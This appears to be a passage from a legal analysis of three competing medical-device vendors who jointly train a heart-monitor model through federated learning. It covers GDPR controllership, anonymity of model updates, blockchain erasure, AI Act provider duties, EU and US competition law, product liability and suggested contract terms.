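B can't avoid this by pointing out that it never saw A's records. The CJEU held in 2018, in a case about Facebook fan pages, that a company can be a joint controller without access to the data. But in *Fashion ID* (2019), the court limited joint control to the steps that a company helps to decide. B therefore shares responsibility for the exchange but not for how A collects its patients' heart readings.

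Recent draft guidance on a related subject takes the same approach. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*, a developer that trains on a dataset collected by someone else may be an independent controller, but the answer changes if the developer and the collector decide together how and why to collect the data. Vendors that plan a model jointly from the start are closer to that joint arrangement.

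### Are the updates personal data?

Law firms recommend federated learning partly because it avoids pooling patient records. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* notes that pooling can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits companies to the data they need. But the GDPR still applies to exchanging model updates if they contain personal data, meaning information about someone the holder can identify.

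In *Federated Learning* (2025), which covers training without a server, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection authority advise against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. When designing the system, the controller has to assess case by case whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the participants exchange. The two authorities consider such extraction difficult in most cases, and possible for only a fraction of the training data. They don't present the paper as official EDPS policy.

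The most relevant judgment is the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information that linked them to names. The SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

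The CJEU held that such data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, if the second can't identify anyone. But it also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the viewpoint of the organisation that collects it. The SRB therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte couldn't identify them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the judgment as confirming that the status of data depends on who holds it.

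Vendor A holds its patients' records, so it can link an update to them far more easily than B can. If the update is personal data for A, the judgment suggests that A must tell its patients about B and C when it collects their readings, even if B and C could not identify anyone.

### The draft test for anonymity

In July 2026, the EDPB proposed a more detailed test in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. Several points in the draft matter to competing vendors:

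- A processor has to judge the data from its controller's viewpoint. A neutral host that receives only masked updates would still be handling personal data if the updates are personal for A. A rival that uses updates for its own purposes judges them from its own viewpoint, though as a joint controller it would probably still share responsibility for the exchange.
- A company's means of identifying people include those it could hire. B's lack of skill in attacking models is a weak defence if a consultant could do it.
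- Passing data on can change its status. If B is reasonably likely to send A's updates to a company that may be able to identify the patients, the updates become personal data for B as well.
- A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition. It can support technical protection such as masks, but not replace it.

The draft also explains when an inference counts as being about a particular person. Its example applies the same anonymisation process to two versions of a dataset, $D$ and $D'$, where $D'$ leaves out John Smith's records. If someone can infer the same thing about Smith from both results, the inference comes from general patterns and not from his data.

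This closely resembles the definition of differential privacy, so a guarantee with a small $\varepsilon$ should be good evidence that an update is anonymous, provided the guarantee covers all of a patient's records. A large $\varepsilon$, like the highest among Google's keyboard models, would be very weak evidence.

The law may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would rewrite the definition of personal data to follow *EDPS v SRB*. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS expressed "marked unease" about this in February 2026, and the EU institutions were still negotiating in the summer. A narrower definition would probably help B and C more than A, which can identify its own patients under either definition.

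### When is the finished model anonymous?

According to Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but its owner has to show that it is. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person whose data went into it. The test covers data extracted from the parameters or revealed in answers to queries, and it has to consider outsiders who might get hold of the model.

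A regulator may accept less testing for a model that stays inside one company than for one that anybody can download. A model used by A, B and C falls between the two. Each holds a full copy, so the weakest security among the three affects the assessment for all of them. If the model goes into monitors that patients take home, the vendors also have to consider whether someone could copy it from the device. They should keep records of the attacks they tested, because a regulator that can't confirm their claim may find them in breach of their duty to demonstrate compliance.

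Suppose C had no legal basis for using its patients' readings. The EDPB says a regulator could fine C or order it to delete the unlawful part of its data. If deleting only that part is not possible, the regulator could order the deletion of the entire training dataset or even the model, provided that is proportionate. An order against C alone would not automatically apply to A's copy. But the EDPB expects a company that uses a model to check whether someone else trained it on unlawful data, and A could hardly ignore a published decision against C. A could therefore lose the use of the model because of records it was never allowed to see.

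### Erasing data from a permanent ledger

When a patient asks A to erase their data, A can delete the readings from its own machines. If the model also counts as personal data, A may have to remove the patient's influence from it, which current unlearning methods do only approximately. A ledger adds another difficulty, because deleting an old entry breaks the chain.

The EDPB does not accept this as an excuse. Controllers have to plan for erasure when they design the system, and if they have not, they may need to delete the whole blockchain. After the first version of the EDPB's guidelines came out in 2025, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that this advice did not reflect how blockchains work. The final version, from July 2026, keeps the advice.

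Most federated-learning ledgers hold only a hash of each update and store the update elsewhere. But a hash of personal data is also personal data, according to the EDPB, so the hash of an update has to be treated as personal whenever the update is. The EDPB's advice is to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain. Where it is necessary, one option is a keyed hash, which works like this:

1. A combines its update with a secret key and calculates a hash from both.
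2. It writes the hash to the ledger, and stores the update and the key on its own machines.
3. When A has to erase the update, it deletes the update and the key.
4. The hash remains on the ledger, but nobody should be able to connect it with a person any more.

The other vendors would also have to delete their copies. Nobody could then use the ledger to prove what A sent, which was one of the main reasons for having it. The GDPR allows companies to keep data that they need for legal claims or to meet a legal duty, so the vendors could delay deletion until claims are no longer likely. They would have to justify how long they keep the data, and they couldn't keep everything for as long as the ledger exists.

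The EDPB prefers permissioned ledgers because it is clearer who is responsible for them. Validators that only check an entry's format might not be controllers. The EDPB suggests that the contract could give one controller administrative powers to oversee the ledger and guard against misuse by a group of members, which would bring back part of the operator's role. If some validators are outside the EU, the rules on international transfers also apply, and the vendors could require each validator to sign the EU's standard contractual clauses before it joins.

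The EDPB also recommends other tools for anyone who does not need a blockchain's strong protection against changes. Three vendors could use the signed summaries described earlier, which each vendor can delete.

### Who is the provider of a shared model?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most duties on the provider. The provider is the company or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark.

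The legislation is fairly clear about the heart monitors. If AI is a safety component of a medical device, the manufacturer that sells the device under its own name counts as the provider of the AI. A, B and C would therefore each be the provider of the AI in its own monitors, although none of them made the model alone.

Each would need technical documentation that describes the training data, including its origin and main characteristics. A can write this for its own records but needs B and C to describe theirs. The EDPB points out that providers of high-risk AI must also declare that their system complies with EU data protection law, so A would have to declare this for a model trained partly on records it has never seen.

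These duties have not started yet for medical devices. The AI Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. But EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to document their software and report serious incidents. An outside body usually has to assess software of this kind before sale, and significant changes may need a new assessment. The vendors therefore can't let gossip averaging continuously update monitors that patients are using. They have to choose a version, freeze it, test it and release it.

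Different rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as large language models, since 2 August 2025. The Commission published guidelines on them in July 2025. EUbusiness reports that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that only classifies heart rhythms would not qualify.

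If several organisations develop a general-purpose model together, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator, according to the law firm Freshfields. In some cases, the consortium itself may be the provider. The European Commission's guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

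A group without a coordinator has only the second option, which may not work well because an informal group has no address an authority can write to and no bank account to pay a fine from. Under the AI Act's definition of a provider, an authority could instead treat every member that releases the model under its own name as a provider. It would probably prefer this to finding that nobody was responsible.

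Most real projects do have a coordinator. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training a language model as six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet by many contributors, this gives

$$6 \times 72 \times 10^9 \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

This is almost five times the threshold. Covenant AI organised the training and published the model, so it is the obvious candidate to be the provider, even though others supplied the computing power.

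A provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, providers must also report incidents if their models pose systemic risks, which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Covenant-72B is far below that level.

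Under the guidelines, if C leaves the group with a copy of a general-purpose model and trains it further, C becomes a provider once that training has used more than a third of the original computation. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, that threshold would be about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. C might also become a provider earlier, by releasing its copy under its own name.

### When does an exchange between rivals break competition law?

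Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Companies can break it just by exchanging information. In a 2024 judgment about Portuguese banks (*Banco BPN*), the EU's Court of Justice held that sharing planned loan terms could be unlawful even without an agreement on prices or proof that it harmed competition.

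The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list future prices and production plans among the most sensitive kinds of information. Costs, sales volumes and research programmes can also be sensitive. Information is usually less sensitive if it is old, public or combined from many companies. Companies can't avoid the rules by passing sensitive information through a third party or an algorithm.

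Model updates could contain such information. Parameters of a shared pricing model might reveal how A plans to set its prices. Unmasked updates in MELLODDY could have shown rivals which molecules a company was working on, which is clearly sensitive. Heart readings are less useful to a competitor, but the record counts used to weight the updates may be more useful. If A, B and C report 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients each month, they tell one another how many customers they currently have. They could avoid this by masking the record counts along with the updates, so that they learn only the total of 10,000, or by using equal weights.

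An older CJEU case shows how rivals can share customer data lawfully. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), Spanish banks exchanged information on borrowers' credit histories through a register. The CJEU held that this did not in principle restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not tell which bank had supplied the information, and all lenders could use the register on equal terms, in law and in practice.

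A masked mesh would help A, B and C meet the second condition, although two of them could still collude to identify the third's contribution. An unmasked mesh would not help. The first condition depends on the market, and the vendors would fail it if they were the only three makers of heart monitors.

The third condition matters when B and C want to expel A or refuse a fourth company. Competitors may normally choose their partners. Excluding a rival becomes a problem when the model is so important that a company can't compete effectively without it, especially if the remaining members have a large share of the market. Article 102 of the same treaty also prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. A group that can remove a competitor with two votes should therefore do so only on objective grounds, such as proven sabotage.

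Joint research can also qualify for an exemption under a 2023 EU regulation. Competitors can use it if their combined market share is at most 25% and they meet several other conditions, including that all of them normally get full access to the final results. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the unequal deals that economists recommend, in which the largest vendor gets a better model than the others. Such deals are not automatically illegal, but the vendors would have to justify each one individually.

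### The position in the United States

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, American courts usually weigh the harm from an exchange of information against its benefits. Federal agencies once had a policy of not normally challenging certain exchanges in health care if a third party managed the data, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic covered at least five providers, none contributing more than 25%. Three vendors in a mesh would not have qualified, because they would have had too few contributors and no third party. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, so its figures are now only a rough guide to what they used to consider safe.

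A more recent case deals directly with training. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, some of whom compete with each other. Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, the company may train its models on landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. Makers of heart monitors would find this rule easy to follow, but a fraud model trained on year-old data might be of little use.

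American law also gives groups some freedom to expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative did not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member, unless it had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete. Joint research ventures that notify the federal authorities generally risk paying only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case.

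### A patient whose alarm did not sound

Suppose the monitors sound an alarm when a patient's score is above a threshold. Local training moves the threshold to 2 at A and 4 at B. C should send 5, but it sends 8 because its staff mislabelled some records. Averaging the three values with equal weights gives a threshold of 4.67 instead of 3.67. One of A's patients has a stroke after a score of 4, which would have set off the alarm at 3.67 but does not at 4.67.

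The patient can sue A. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software is a product and a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that C contributed to the defect. (For a monitor already on the market by that date, the patient would have to rely on the older directive, which is less clear about software.)

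Whether the patient can also sue B and C is less clear. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable as well, and a component can be intangible. If the component is the finished model, A, B and C made it together, and each may be liable for the full amount. If each update is a separate component, only C's was defective, and B has a good defence. C might argue that an update is mere information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The directive does not mention jointly trained models, so a court would have to choose between these readings.

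The patient might not have to explain how the model went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect probably existed or probably caused the harm, the court must presume that point unless the company disproves it. A may struggle to do so without C's records.

A would also struggle to recover its money from C. If the vendors masked their updates, A knows only that the three values added up to 14, not that C sent 8. A can prove C's mistake only if C signed a copy of its update and someone kept it.

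Meanwhile, A has to report the stroke to the authorities. EU medical-device law allows at most 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. B's and C's monitors contain the same faulty threshold, but because A reports to the authorities rather than to its competitors, they might find out only later. Each manufacturer is responsible for correcting or recalling its own devices. If A returns to an older version, it can't stop B from continuing to sell the faulty one.

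An operator that had distributed the model could have warned everyone and sent out a replacement. But A would still have been liable to its own patient, because liability depends on who made and sold the monitor.

### What the contract should cover

Vendors can settle many of these questions between themselves before they start training.

| Problem | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Patients don't know whom to contact about their data | One vendor acts as the contact, and the others must answer its requests within a fixed time |
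| One vendor uses data unlawfully | Each guarantees the legality of its own data and compensates the others if it was wrong |
| A vendor has to document data it can't see | Each supplies a description of its dataset and its test results |
| Nobody is clearly the provider | The contract names a coordinator, or makes each vendor the provider of what it sells |
| One vendor discovers a fault | It warns the others within 24 hours, and all stop releasing the affected version |
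| Nobody can tell who caused a fault | Each keeps signed copies of its updates, which an independent auditor may open in a dispute |
| Updates reveal business plans | Lawyers approve the data and the model's purpose in advance, and masks are compulsory |
| Members expel a competitor unfairly | Expulsion requires written reasons and allows an appeal to an outsider |

The safety warning is also an exchange of information between competitors, so it should identify the faulty version and the danger to patients but leave out A's sales figures and plans for new products.

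These terms bind only the vendors. The patient can still claim the full amount from A, and a regulator can treat C as a controller even if the contract calls it something else. C's promise to compensate the others is worth little if C goes bankrupt, so the contract should also require insurance.

The vendors could go further and set up a joint company. The EDPB "strongly encourages" this for some public blockchains, where the members jointly decide on the rules and no controller instructs them. The company would then be the controller. For A, B and C, it could also hold the insurance, keep the documentation and act as the model's provider where the law allows. It would not need to run a server or see any updates. But its directors would have to decide which version to release, when to withdraw it and who may join, so the vendors would still have to agree on who appoints the directors.
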